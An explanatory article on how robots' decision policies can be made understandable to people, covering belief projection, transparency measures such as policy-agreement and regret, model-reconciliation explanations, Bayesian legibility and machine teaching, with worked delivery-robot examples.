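# Explaining robot policies to the people who use them: interactive explanation, measures of transparency and belief projection

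## What a robot policy is and why people mispredict it

A robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Researchers look for ways to teach this rule to people who own a robot, work beside it or certify it as safe, so that they can predict what it will do in situations where they have never watched it. This work draws on robotics, machine learning and the psychology of teaching. Explaining policies is hard partly because many now come from training and were not written by an engineer, and partly because users who don't know the policy tend to assume that the robot judges situations as they do.

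A delivery robot is a recurring example in this literature. In *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) imagine one that must bring a package to a destination when a patch of mud lies on the direct route. The robot goes around the mud, which takes two extra steps. Because the direct route was open, someone watching can infer that crossing mud counts against a route, but not how much. Suppose that on the next delivery a second patch lies beside the first, so that the direct route still crosses only one patch but going around both takes four extra steps. The watcher cannot tell which way the robot will go, because the first delivery shows that the robot treats crossing a patch as at least as bad as two extra steps, but not how much worse.

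Even that conclusion assumes that the robot swerved because of the mud. Lee and colleagues assume an observer who knows everything about the robot's task except how much each consideration counts. A passer-by knows much less and might think the robot was avoiding a shadow or a pedestrian. Delivery robots are already in commercial use. Cansler (2026), in *Wonder's delivery robots move past pilot phase*, reports that the food company Wonder and its robot supplier Avride are expanding their service to four markets.

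### The vocabulary of policies and rewards

Researchers usually describe such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (where the robot is, where the mud lies), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A policy π assigns an action to every state, π(s) = a. A programmer may write the policy by hand, a planning algorithm may compute it, or a training process may produce it, and it need not be the best policy for the task (Qian and Unhelkar, 2022, *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*).

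The reward function says how good or costly each step is. In most of the work on explanation it is a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁(s, a, s′) + w₂φ₂(s, a, s′) + …

Each φ describes one fact about the move from state s to state s′ by action a, and each w is the weight given to that fact. The delivery robot has features for crossing mud, recharging the battery, and taking a step. An optimal policy picks the route with the largest discounted total reward. Only the ratios between weights affect its choices, so doubling every weight does not change the best route.

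Inverse reinforcement learning reverses this calculation by starting from observed behaviour and inferring which weights would have made that behaviour the best available. Each comparison between the route the robot took and one it could have taken rules out some weights. Lee and colleagues use this method to model a person watching the robot, on the grounds that people infer each other's goals from behaviour in a similar way.

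People's reasoning about a robot only loosely resembles inverse reinforcement learning. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate Reward Functions*, Huang, Held and colleagues base their method on the assumption that people will not perform the inference exactly. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations* (2024), supports this assumption. In one experiment, participants studied a robot's behaviour, predicted its routes in new settings and then guessed its reward weights. On the delivery task, 91 of the 202 people whose guesses Lee recorded got the signs wrong, mistaking a penalty for a reward or the reverse. Lee concludes that people probably do not perform inverse reinforcement learning the way the algorithm does, and suspects that on a harder task some of them resorted to imitating the paths they had seen.

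### Why nobody can simply read the policy out

An engineer can open a hand-written policy and find the line about mud. In a neural network, the same rule is spread across a very large number of numerical parameters, and none of them has to represent mud. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) note in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that systems that learn from data develop internal representations that may not translate into human vocabulary at all. In the worst case, people cannot predict what a robot has learned to do until they have deployed and extensively tested it, according to *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023).

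Some learned policies have no reward function. In imitation learning, the robot learns from human demonstrations to map states directly to actions. An observer can still fit reward weights to the robot's behaviour, but those weights are the observer's summary of the behaviour, and the robot does not use them.

A current example of a robot controlled by a learned model comes from car manufacturing. On 10 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of that type. In a pilot on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany, it moved the arms and hands of Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids while a companion model kept track of the workflow. The robots took metal brackets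 out of bulk bins in the order the line needed and placed them in the matching containers. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, they succeeded 96% of the time, but DeepMind did not disclose the number or length of the trials. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance fell only slightly when the robots moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*).

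A worker told only that a robot succeeds, say, 96% of the time doesn't know how it fails the other 4%. If the robot stops and waits when it cannot grip a bracket, the worker has to respond differently than if it puts the bracket in the wrong container and carries on.

When a robot does have a reward function, Lee and colleagues doubted that publishing the weights would let people predict its behaviour, because going from weights to behaviour requires planning. A person has to add up the rewards along a whole route and compare the total with the alternatives. This gets harder as the number of features grows, and harder still when a feature, such as "aggressiveness" in driving, can't be measured by eye.

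Lee's thesis tests this doubt with 204 people online. One group saw the weights as a bar chart with the numbers alongside, visible throughout. Another watched demonstrations, with tests and corrections in between, and the rest got both. Everyone then predicted the robot's routes in new settings, and Lee scored the answers by regret, the reward the robot would lose by following the predicted route instead of its best one. Mean regret was 0.66 with weights alone, 0.24 with demonstrations and tests, and 0.22 with both. Most of the gap came from a task in which the robot could fetch a skateboard to reduce the penalty for later moves, so people had to weigh the trip to get it against the distance still to go. In that task, mean regret was 1.07 with weights alone and 0.33 with demonstrations and tests.

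The people given only the weights still rated their own understanding at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.65 for those who had worked through the demonstrations. Lee collected these ratings before the final test, when the weights-only group had not yet seen any of their mistakes.

The demonstration groups had practised on the task while the weights group had only read about it, so this is not a clean comparison of numbers with examples. In contrast, Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, found direct reward information effective at every level of complexity they tried, although understanding fell and workload rose as the number of features grew. By Lee's account, their demonstrations were chosen by a method that picks the moments at which the best and worst actions differ most in value, without modelling what the viewer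 already believes. Perhaps numbers work better than examples chosen that way, but worse than examples fitted to the learner and combined with practice. Neither study tests that directly. Together they support the narrower conclusion that weights can help when the planning is easy, but that a person who has them may still be unable to say what the robot will do.

### Two beliefs that people run together

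A person's mental model of a robot is what they believe about how it behaves and why. Qian and Unhelkar represent a mental model as a set of competing hypotheses, each with a probability. Their example is a simulated rescue robot that works in a fixed order: put out the fire, clear the debris, pick up the patient, go to the hospital. A first responder who has never seen it might guess that it does the nearest job first, or that it fetches the patient first because it is driving an ambulance. These guesses are sensible but wrong. Watching the robot helps, because seeing it drive past the patient towards the fire makes the second guess hard to believe.

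That hypothesis mixes a belief about the task, that a rescuer ought to see to the patient first, with a belief about the machine, that this robot will do so. A person can be right about either and wrong about the other. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) separates these beliefs in an image-classification task. A participant who recognizes a barn in a picture has judged the picture correctly. If the same participant expects the classifier to answer "barn" and it answers "flagpole", the participant has mispredicted the classifier.

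Belief projection is the error of treating one's own judgement of the right answer as a prediction of the machine's. Yang and colleagues found that people without explanations made predictions much like those of someone projecting. Projection is a reasonable starting point, because a robot that does its job well will often do what a competent person would. It fails when the robot would act differently from the person, which is when an accurate prediction would be most useful. For example, someone who would never push a cart through mud will expect the delivery robot to go round any amount of it.

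People can also mispredict a robot without projecting. They may read too much into a single run or, like some of Lee's participants, have the right weights but fail at the planning. To correct their predictions, people who project need to see the robot do something they would not have done themselves, while people who cannot work out the consequences of the weights need to see those consequences on a map.

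### What an explanation can look like

An explanation may cover one action (a local explanation) or the whole policy (a global one). People usually ask for local explanations. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, review work that starts with the questions "what are you going to do?", "how?" and "why?" and moves on to counterfactual ones, such as why the robot did one thing instead of another. "It went round because crossing mud is penalised" answers such a question but doesn't help the listener predict what the robot will do when the detour takes four steps. Global methods are meant to help people predict the robot's behaviour. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, define transparency as understandability and predictability, and try to improve it by showing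 people a selection of the robot's runs. Such a selection may well omit the odd manoeuvre that prompted a user's question.

A robot's policy can also be explained by showing or by telling. A demonstration needs no shared vocabulary, and explanation by example works with any kind of model, but the viewer has to generalise from what they see. Words and diagrams can state the general point directly, but only if someone has found terms that fit what the robot learned. Habibian and colleagues similarly distinguish implicit from explicit communication. If a robot arm learning to assemble a chair has not settled where a leg goes, it may move the leg towards one place and then another, which lets its teacher infer the uncertainty, or it may mark both places on a screen.

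Adding explicit signals does not always help. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested two aids for understanding a learned agent. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a scene that influenced a choice, and reward bars break the expected reward down by type. Only people given both aids formed significantly better mental models than people given no explanation. However, using both took disproportionate mental effort, and in some situations people with both aids predicted the agent's next action less accurately than everyone else.

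Finally, an algorithm can choose what to explain by selecting examples based on its estimate of what the user believes, or the user can choose by asking questions. Qian and Unhelkar point out that relying on questions alone has a weakness, because it assumes people know what they do not know. Someone who is projecting has no reason to ask, because the robot's behaviour seems obvious to them.

### What a wrong mental model costs

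Qian and Unhelkar sum up the practical harm as misuse or disuse. Misuse includes relying on a machine where it will fail. Sreedharan and colleagues cite the early versions of Tesla's Autopilot, whose designers seemed to expect, unrealistically, that drivers could return to full alertness and take over when the system met a situation it could not handle. In that case the designers had a faulty model of the driver, but the driver's model of the car matters too, because a driver who can foresee where the system will fail has some chance of being ready.

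The opposite mistake, underrating the robot, wastes effort. Lee and colleagues mention the new owner of a robot vacuum who wonders how much of the floor to clear for it. An owner who underrates the vacuum will tidy far more than necessary, or keep stopping it to steer it away from clutter it would have avoided. In a team, a wrong prediction can do more harm than wasting effort. If the first responder expects the rescue robot to collect the patient and it heads for the fire, nobody collects the patient. Similarly, a teacher who wrongly thinks the arm has learned to fit chair legs will stop teaching too early.

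### Kinds of evidence

Formal theory and simulated learners can show what people would infer from given examples if they reasoned as the model assumes, but not whether anyone reasons that way. Experiments with image classifiers and language models collect many predictions under tight control, so they are well suited to detecting belief projection, though each prediction usually concerns a single answer rather than a sequence of actions. Studies with simulated robots do involve sequences of actions, often in small grid worlds. Lee's online studies disguised the mud and the skateboard as coloured shapes, which stops people from using what they know about mud but also leaves them little to project. With a physical robot, researchers can check whether an explanation changes what people do. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), for example, participants give corrective demonstrations to a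 real robot arm, and the objective measure is how good a reward function those demonstrations yield. Researchers also test whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually determined the robot's action. Users' correct predictions can't establish this, because a false account of a robot may still predict its behaviour well.

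## Formal measures of how well a person understands a robot

The simplest way to find out how well someone understands a robot is to ask what it will do and count the right answers. Qian and Unhelkar extend this idea to the whole policy. They define a user's policy knowledge as

K = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π_R(s) = π_U(s)]

where the sum runs over every state s in the set S, π_R is the robot's policy and π_U is the policy the user thinks it follows. The bracket equals 1 when the two policies give the same action and 0 when they differ, so K is the fraction of states in which the user would predict the robot correctly. Qian and Unhelkar equate K = 0 with having no knowledge, though someone guessing blindly among four possible moves would already score about 0.25.

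K counts every wrong prediction equally. Regret makes costly mistakes count for more. In symbols, Lee and colleagues' score is

regret = R(ξ*) − R(ξ_U)

Here ξ* is the robot's best path, ξ_U is the path the user predicts from the same starting point, and R is the total reward of a path under the robot's true weights. Regret is near zero when the predicted path is nearly as good as the robot's, even if the two share few steps.

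### Two users with the same K

An invented example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose a delivery robot is penalized 1 point for each step and 3 points for each patch of mud, the ratio in Lee and colleagues' delivery task. At each of ten junctions, the robot can go straight through some mud or take a detour. Ana believes the penalty for a patch is 5 points, and Ben believes it is 1.

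| Junctions | Mud patches on the direct route | Extra steps in the detour | Robot | Ana predicts | Ben predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2 | detour | detour | detour |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | through | through | through |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | through | detour | through |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | detour | detour | through |

Ana and Ben each predict the robot's choice correctly at nine of ten junctions, so K is 0.9 for both. Ana's one mistake is to expect a detour with a cost of 4 where the robot crosses mud with a cost of 3, so her regret is 1. Ben expects the robot to cross ten patches of mud, at a total cost of 30, when a detour would cost 12, so his regret is 18.

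Their scores also depend on which junctions the examiner picks, even if their beliefs stay the same. Only Ben gets full marks if the examiner leaves out the ten-patch junction, and only Ana does if the examiner leaves out the junction with the four-step detour. Both would score 100% on the eight easy junctions alone and 50% on the two hard ones alone.

Real examiners also have to choose which states to ask about, because nobody can question a person about every one. Qian and Unhelkar's simulated recycling robot has about 80,000 states. They set 20 multiple-choice questions per robot, drawing half at random and writing the other half from their knowledge of the robot. Random questions give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of K. With ten questions, someone whose true K is 0.75 could easily score anything from 50% to 100%. Hand-picked questions can test the situations that people tend to get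 wrong, but the score then depends on the examiner's idea of what is difficult. The average of 75% that Qian and Unhelkar report combines both types of question, so it measures performance on their chosen set of questions and is not an estimate of K.

An average score can also hide which actions a person predicts wrongly. If a robot nearly always does the sensible thing, a person can score well by always predicting that it will. Researchers who study belief projection therefore report sensitivity and specificity, which separately measure how well a person predicts the machine's correct answers and its errors.

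Regret has different weaknesses. It depends on the arbitrary scale of the reward weights, so researchers can compare figures from two tasks only if they fix that scale. Lee and colleagues do this by scaling the weight vector to a length of one. More seriously, regret measures the loss to the robot. If two corridors are equally long and the robot takes the left one, a nurse who expected it to take the right one has a regret of zero but may still be standing in its way. For someone who shares a floor with the robot, K over the places where they meet is probably the better measure, though regret is closer to what matters for someone deciding whether to send it on an errand.

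### Whether predicting is understanding

A common objection to all such tests is that people can predict a robot without understanding it. Someone who has watched a hundred deliveries may know that the robot turns left at the fountain without knowing why.

Researchers usually address this by testing people in held-out situations, which did not appear during teaching. Lee and colleagues asked for predictions in six new environments, two each of low, medium and high difficulty. Knowing about the fountain doesn't help on a map without one, so a person who does well there must have learned something more general.

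This is a good reply, but it works only if the new situations distinguish between the explanations a person might plausibly hold. Suppose someone thinks the robot avoids dark ground, when it actually avoids mud. If mud is the only dark ground on the map, that person will predict the robot's behavior as well as someone who knows about mud. A hundred more maps of the same sort wouldn't reveal the difference, but one with a strip of dark, dry asphalt would. Lee and colleagues could not have caught this kind of error in their tests because they told participants at the start which features mattered to the robot. The tests measured whether people had learned the relative weights of those features and could plan with them.

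Qian and Unhelkar tried to test directly whether participants understood the reasons for the robot's behaviour. After the prediction questions, they gave participants a list of suggested objectives for the robot and asked them to rank the list, strike out wrong entries and add their own explanations. The average mark was 3.56 out of 5. This kind of question can identify people who predict well for the wrong reasons, but it may also give low marks to people who understand the robot intuitively but can't explain it.

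How much the objection matters depends on what the person needs to do. Accurate predictions in new situations are enough for someone who only has to keep out of the robot's way, but an engineer who has to change the robot's behaviour needs to know what causes it.

### Comparing the robot's model with the person's

Another approach is to compare what drives the robot with what the person thinks drives it. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, represent both as probability distributions over the robot's beliefs, goals and plans. In the simple case, where the robot has one definite plan π_R and one definite set of beliefs and goals b_R, the distance between the two models is the cross-entropy

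H = −log P_H(π_R | b_R) − log P_H(b_R)

where P_H is the probability that the person assigns. If someone gives the robot's true beliefs and goal a probability of 1/4, and its true plan a probability of 1/2 given those, the distance is 2 + 1 = 3 bits (using logarithms to base 2). It falls to zero when the person is certain of the truth. The value of telling the person something is its information gain, which is the amount by which it reduces H.

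The robot can't observe P_H directly, so it works from an estimate. Persiani and Hellström assume that the person's model has the same form as the robot's own. They tested the method with ten people, who looked at pictures of a simulated warehouse robot, read its planned actions a few at a time and guessed which of three goals it had. When the robot announced the most informative actions first, such as what it would pick up and which door it would leave by, people guessed correctly 85% of the time after about two actions. To reach the same accuracy, they needed half the plan when they read it backwards and almost all of it when they read it in its natural order. Reducing the modelled distance was therefore associated with better predictions, at least in this small study, where people could see the whole floor and had only three goals to choose from.

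A close match between models doesn't guarantee good predictions, however, because the effect of an error depends on which decisions it changes. Ana and Ben are each off by 2 about the penalty for mud, so a simple comparison of weights scores them equally, as K does, even though Ben's mistake leads to a loss 18 times as large.

### Explanation as model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, use the gap between the two models to define what an explanation is. A robot's plan π* may be the best one given what the robot knows and still look foolish to a person whose information is out of date. The robot can then supply a set of corrections E that turns the person's model M_H into an updated model M′_H, in which the plan is optimal:

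C(π*, M′_H) = min over π of C(π, M′_H)

C is the cost of a plan in a given model. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it meets this condition, and minimally complete if no smaller set of corrections meets it.

For example, a rescue robot is working in a damaged building. The commander's map shows a short corridor as open and a longer one as blocked by rubble. In fact, the short corridor has collapsed, the longer one is clear, and a wall has fallen in a back room that is irrelevant to the mission. The robot takes the longer corridor. Reporting all three differences would be a full model patch. If the robot reported only that the longer corridor is clear, the commander would see that the plan can work but would still think the short corridor was better. The minimally complete explanation is that the longer corridor is clear and the short one has collapsed.

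The right explanation therefore depends on who is listening. A second commander who already knew about the collapse would need only one correction. Sreedharan and colleagues compare this to a physician, who explains a diagnosis differently to a patient and to a colleague.

Chakraborti and colleagues ran two studies in a setting like this. In the first, participants played the robot and marked corrections on a teammate's map to justify 12 plans. The 12 people who could say as much as they liked mostly reported every difference, contrary to the prediction that people would leave out irrelevant details. Another ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The instructions steered everyone towards annotating maps, so the study can't show that people would choose this form of explanation unprompted. Many participants added written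 comments, some of which compared the cost of the plan with that of the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plan was optimal or only workable. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. The great majority of those who asked could then answer correctly, and they could usually tell when an explanation proved only that the plan would work. Chakraborti and colleagues analysed only the people who had asked, and had no comparison group that asked but received no explanation. The result therefore shows that people can use such explanations, but not how much the explanations improved their judgement.

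In theory, people should ask for an explanation only when the robot's plan looks suboptimal on their own map. In the study, they asked about a third of the time when the plan was optimal on their map, and failed to ask about 40% of the time when it was not. The scoring helps explain the extra requests. Players lost 5 points for asking, which was worthwhile if they expected the explanation to raise their chance of a right answer by more than about seven percentage points, so a cautious player would ask often. The missing requests are harder to explain this way. The theory assumes that people can work out the best plan on their own map, but Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that they could not always do so.

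Model reconciliation also aims only to make one plan look right. After a minimally complete explanation, the commander still doesn't know about the fallen wall and may mispredict what the robot will do on the next mission. Minimally complete explanations of several plans can also conflict, because a correction that justifies a later plan may make an earlier plan look suboptimal again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a minimally monotonic explanation as the smallest set of corrections that will stay valid whatever the robot explains later.

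### A Bayesian account of readable behaviour

A robot can also make itself easier to understand by the way it moves, without giving an explanation. Researchers developed three measures of this under incompatible assumptions. Explicable behaviour matches what the observer expects, legible behaviour reveals the robot's goal, and predictable behaviour lets the observer foresee the rest of the path. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) derives all three from one model of an observer.

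Like Qian and Unhelkar's users, this observer weighs competing hypotheses about the robot. Each is a model M, whose probability the observer updates by Bayes' rule after seeing the first part of a path, τ_pre. One extra hypothesis, M⁰, stands for "none of the above". It gives every possible behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot moved at random. The three scores are then proportional to these quantities:

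- explicability: 1 − P(M⁰ | τ_pre), the probability that one of the observer's explicit hypotheses is right
- legibility: the total of P(M | τ_pre) over the explicit hypotheses that share the robot's true goal
- predictability: P(τ_post | τ_pre), the probability that the observer gives to the rest of the path the robot will in fact take

The extra hypothesis, M⁰, makes a large difference to legibility. Suppose an office manager assigns a probability of 0.45 to a robot fetching coffee, 0.45 to it fetching mail, and 0.10 to it doing something else (M⁰). The robot then takes a bizarre detour that makes it impossible to reach the mail. The detour has a probability of 0.001 if the robot is fetching coffee, 0 if it is fetching mail, and 0.02 under M⁰. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coffee is now about 0.18 and that of "something else" about 0.82. Under earlier definitions of legibility, which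 left out M⁰, coffee would have a probability of 1 and the detour would count as perfectly legible.

People seem to reason more like the manager with the extra hypothesis. In *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) showed online participants an office containing coffee, mail and unrelated clutter, and told them that the robot might have other tasks. When the robot took an odd detour of this kind, 27 of 30 people answered that it was after neither coffee nor mail. When it approached the coffee in an ordinary way, 28 of 31 identified the goal. The instructions and clutter encouraged the "something else" answer, but uncertain observers and cluttered rooms are also realistic.

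Their other two experiments give weaker support. The theory implies that a roundabout path should surprise people more when the robot has passed up a larger number of better ones. Among 22 participants, average surprise was 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more alternatives and 7.6 on the map with fewer, a small difference (p = 0.04). The theory also implies that a path is equally explicable whether it fits one hypothesis or two. Two groups of about 30 people gave surprise ratings of 2.2 and 1.9 on a seven-point scale. These did not differ significantly, but a modest difference could easily go undetected in groups of that size.

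Explicability is a limited measure of understanding because it is high whenever the observer has some hypothesis that fits the robot's behaviour, even a false one. A robot can therefore score well by behaving as people wrongly expect it to, which Sreedharan and colleagues compare to a white lie. Legibility and predictability, by contrast, are high only when the observer's conclusion is true. An observer who is never surprised may have an accurate model of the robot, or may have an inaccurate one and not have seen the robot do anything that would reveal the error.

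### Asking people how well they understand

Most of these studies also asked participants to rate things such as their understanding, satisfaction or trust. Ratings are easy to collect, but they are unreliable substitutes for a prediction test. Satisfaction and trust still matter because they affect whether people will use a robot.

Participants in Lee and colleagues' study rated their understanding lower for the harder skateboard task (3.34 out of 5) than for the delivery task (3.90), and their mean regret was also worse on the skateboard task (0.45, compared with 0.18). But a teaching method that reduced regret left the ratings of understanding unchanged. This may be because every participant did both tasks and could compare them, but saw only one teaching method.

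Qian and Unhelkar's 24 participants did try every teaching method, and their results showed the opposite mismatch. The method had a statistically significant effect on how people rated the learning experience (p = 0.049) but not on their predictions (p = 0.17) or their ranking of the robot's objectives (p = 0.22). With so few people, the study could have missed a real difference in learning. Still, whether it found an effect depended on whether it used the ratings or the exam.

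Ratings of trust are even harder to interpret, because more trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. In Chakraborti and colleagues' second study, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown. Their growing trust was justified, because the robot never proposed a plan that would fail, although participants had been warned that it might. But people who would have trusted any robot that offered explanations would have given the same ratings. To distinguish justified trust from indiscriminate trust, a study would have to include some bad plans and check whether trust fell when they appeared.

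### Scoring the robot instead of the person

A manufacturer that has no users to test yet can assess its robot's transparency against IEEE 7001-2021, a standard from the engineering body IEEE. The standard sets out "measurable, testable levels of transparency" (IEEE, 2021). It covers users, the wider public, certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal proceedings, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. Each group has its own scale because the groups need different information, such as a data log for an accident investigator or the robot's next action for a user.

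Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe the draft from which the standard came. For the users of a robot, the levels in their abbreviated version are:

| Level | What the robot or its maker must provide |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual setting out how the robot behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation in place of a plain manual |
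| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if …?" |
| 5 | Not defined |

An assessor checks only whether each item is present. In one worked example, an imaginary robot teddy bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users because it comes with a manual for parents and an online visual guide. The assessor doesn't ask any parent what the bear will do. The levels for users are not cumulative, and a higher level is not always the right goal. In another example, the maker of a hospital cleaning robot aims only for levels 1 and 2 because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

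The standard uses "transparency" in a different sense from Qian and Unhelkar or Lee and colleagues. Winfield and colleagues define it as a transfer of honest, relevant information in a form meaningful to the recipient, and the test covers what the maker supplies. This makes the standard practical for procurement and designing experiments. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots*, for example, followed it to build a "transparent" version of an interaction, which gave participants more and better information and added gestures and signs.

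However, the levels can't replace testing with users. A level-4 function helps only users who think to ask. Winfield and colleagues cite a study in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. A manufacturer could therefore reach a higher level by adding a feature that makes users' predictions more confident but no more accurate.

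## How an algorithm chooses what to show a person

Measures such as K and regret can show that someone misunderstands a robot. To correct the misunderstanding, a teacher has to choose which of the robot's many possible runs to show, and a person would learn little from most of them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated self-driving car that could face 21,216 traffic situations. In most of these, the car could reach its goal without reacting to the other car on the road. A cautious car and an aggressive one would then drive in much the same way, so a passenger could sit through many such trips without learning which kind of car it was.

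Machine teaching is the study of how to pick the examples that best teach a given learner a given target. Bayesian teaching is the branch that models the learner as updating beliefs by Bayes' rule.

### Predicting what the learner will conclude

A Bayesian teacher knows the target conclusion h and has a model of the learner. For each possible set of examples d, the teacher works out how probable the learner would find h after seeing d, and favours the sets for which that probability is high:

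P_T(d | h) ∝ P_L(h | d)^α

P_T is the probability that the teacher picks the set d, and P_L is the probability that the modelled learner then gives to h. With α = 1, the teacher is twice as likely to pick a set that would leave the learner 80% sure of the target as one that would leave the learner 40% sure. With α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows it picks the best set more and more often. Yang and colleagues used α = 1 to pick photographs that explain an image classifier. Algorithms that teach robot policies usually take the best example they can find.

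*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of teaching someone what an even number is. Three random draws from the even numbers are as likely to produce {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}, but the second set teaches far more. Suppose a learner is undecided at first between "the number 2", "even numbers up to 1,000" and "whole numbers up to 1,000". After {2, 2, 2}, the learner is almost certain of "the number 2", because three 2s would be very unlikely under the other concepts. After {2, 18, 202}, that concept is impossible, and the learner gives "even numbers" a probability of 8/9. It is eight times as probable as "whole numbers" because each of the three draws was twice as likely from a set half the size.

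The formula comes from the psychology of teaching. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) proposed it as a model of how people choose examples for each other and what they infer from examples chosen for them. The learner in the model takes into account that the teacher is trying to help. The paper reports that the model fitted people's behaviour well across three experiments, on concepts defined by rules, by prototypes and by causal structure.

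Ho and colleagues extended the model from concepts to demonstrations. In one experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some were paid for reaching the right goal, and others for helping a partner who would watch their moves to work out which goal was right. The helpers more often approached the goal from a direction that set it apart from the other two (in 1.82 of every 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for the others). In another experiment, people who had to show which coloured tiles were safe wandered through several safe colours and looped between them, as the model predicted, while people who only had to do the task took efficient routes. However, some helpers also swerved on their way to a goal where the model predicted no difference.

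A robot that explains its own policy can't freely exaggerate in this way. If the delivery robot looped around on dry ground to illustrate a point, the viewer would see behaviour that the policy never produces. Huang and colleagues, and most of those who followed them, therefore vary the situation instead of the robot's behaviour. The algorithm chooses a map that reveals something about the policy, and the viewer sees what the robot would really do on it.

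In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021) argue that any method of explaining an AI system has four components: the inference to explain, the medium of explanation, a model of the person and a model of the explainer. For robot policies, the medium is usually a demonstration. The model of the person is much harder to get right, and the rest of the method depends on it.

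### Candidate beliefs, a prior and an update

The teaching algorithm starts from a list of things the person might believe about the robot. Qian and Unhelkar, whose system is called AI Teacher, consider three ways to make this list. A designer could survey users, though their answers may be hard to turn into mathematics. Users could show how they expect the robot to behave, for example by steering it themselves, but fitting a policy to each user may take too much data. The designer could also generate possible reward functions and compute the best policy for each. Qian and Unhelkar chose this third method, shuffling the robot's true weights among its features to produce between 24 and 32 candidates per robot.

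Shuffling the penalties takes little computation and guarantees that the truth is on the list of possible beliefs, but it can leave out obvious mistakes. If the delivery robot loses 3 points for mud and 1 for a step, swapping the two penalties adds only the belief that it loses 1 point for mud and 3 for a step. The list then contains no belief that overestimates the penalty for mud.

Next comes a prior, which is the probability b(e) that the person gives to each candidate e before the lesson. Qian and Unhelkar suggest a uniform prior as one option. Lee and colleagues assume that people already expect a robot to prefer short routes, so their prior gives every step a negative weight. After the person sees an example I, the algorithm updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

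b′(e) ∝ Pr(I | e) b(e)

Pr(I | e) is the probability that the person would have expected this example if e were true. In AI Teacher, an example is a state and the action the robot takes there, so Pr(I | e) is the probability that policy e assigns to that action in that state. Candidate policies that would have led to a different action become less probable or are ruled out.

How fast candidate reward functions drop out depends on how exact the modelled learner is. An exact learner discards every reward function under which the observed path was not the best available. Huang and colleagues doubted that passengers can do this, because it requires telling the best path from one that is very slightly worse. They tried two looser models. In one, the learner keeps any candidate whose best path lies within a distance τ of the observed path. In the other, the learner never discards a candidate but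 multiplies its probability by e^(−λd), where d is the distance. They also tried three measures of distance: the difference in reward, the physical gap between the paths, and whether the car followed the same broad strategy, such as merging ahead of another car or behind it. They chose τ and λ without data from people, looking for values at which the model would learn from several examples instead of one or two.

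### The mud example, worked through

The delivery robot from the start loses 3 points for crossing a patch of mud and 1 for each step. Suppose the person thinks the penalty for mud is equally likely to be 1, 3 or 5 points. On the first map, the robot avoids a patch by taking a detour that adds two steps. On the second, avoiding the mud would add four steps, and the robot drives straight through.

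An exact learner who sees the detour rules out a penalty of 1, because a robot with that penalty would have gone through. A robot with a penalty of 3 or 5 would have taken the detour, so each of those values now has a probability of 1/2. The second run leaves only 3, because a robot with a penalty of 5 would have accepted the four extra steps.

A noisier learner allows for the robot sometimes taking the worse route. Ho and colleagues use a standard rule in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value. With two routes and their noise parameter set to 1, a robot takes the better route 73% of the time if it is better by one point, and 95% of the time if it is better by three. If the penalty for mud is 1, 3 or 5 points, the chance of seeing the first detour is 0.27, 0.73 or 0.95, respectively.

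| | Mud costs 1 | Mud costs 3 | Mud costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exact learner, after the detour | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Exact learner, after both runs | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy learner, after the detour | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Noisy learner, after both runs | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.24 |

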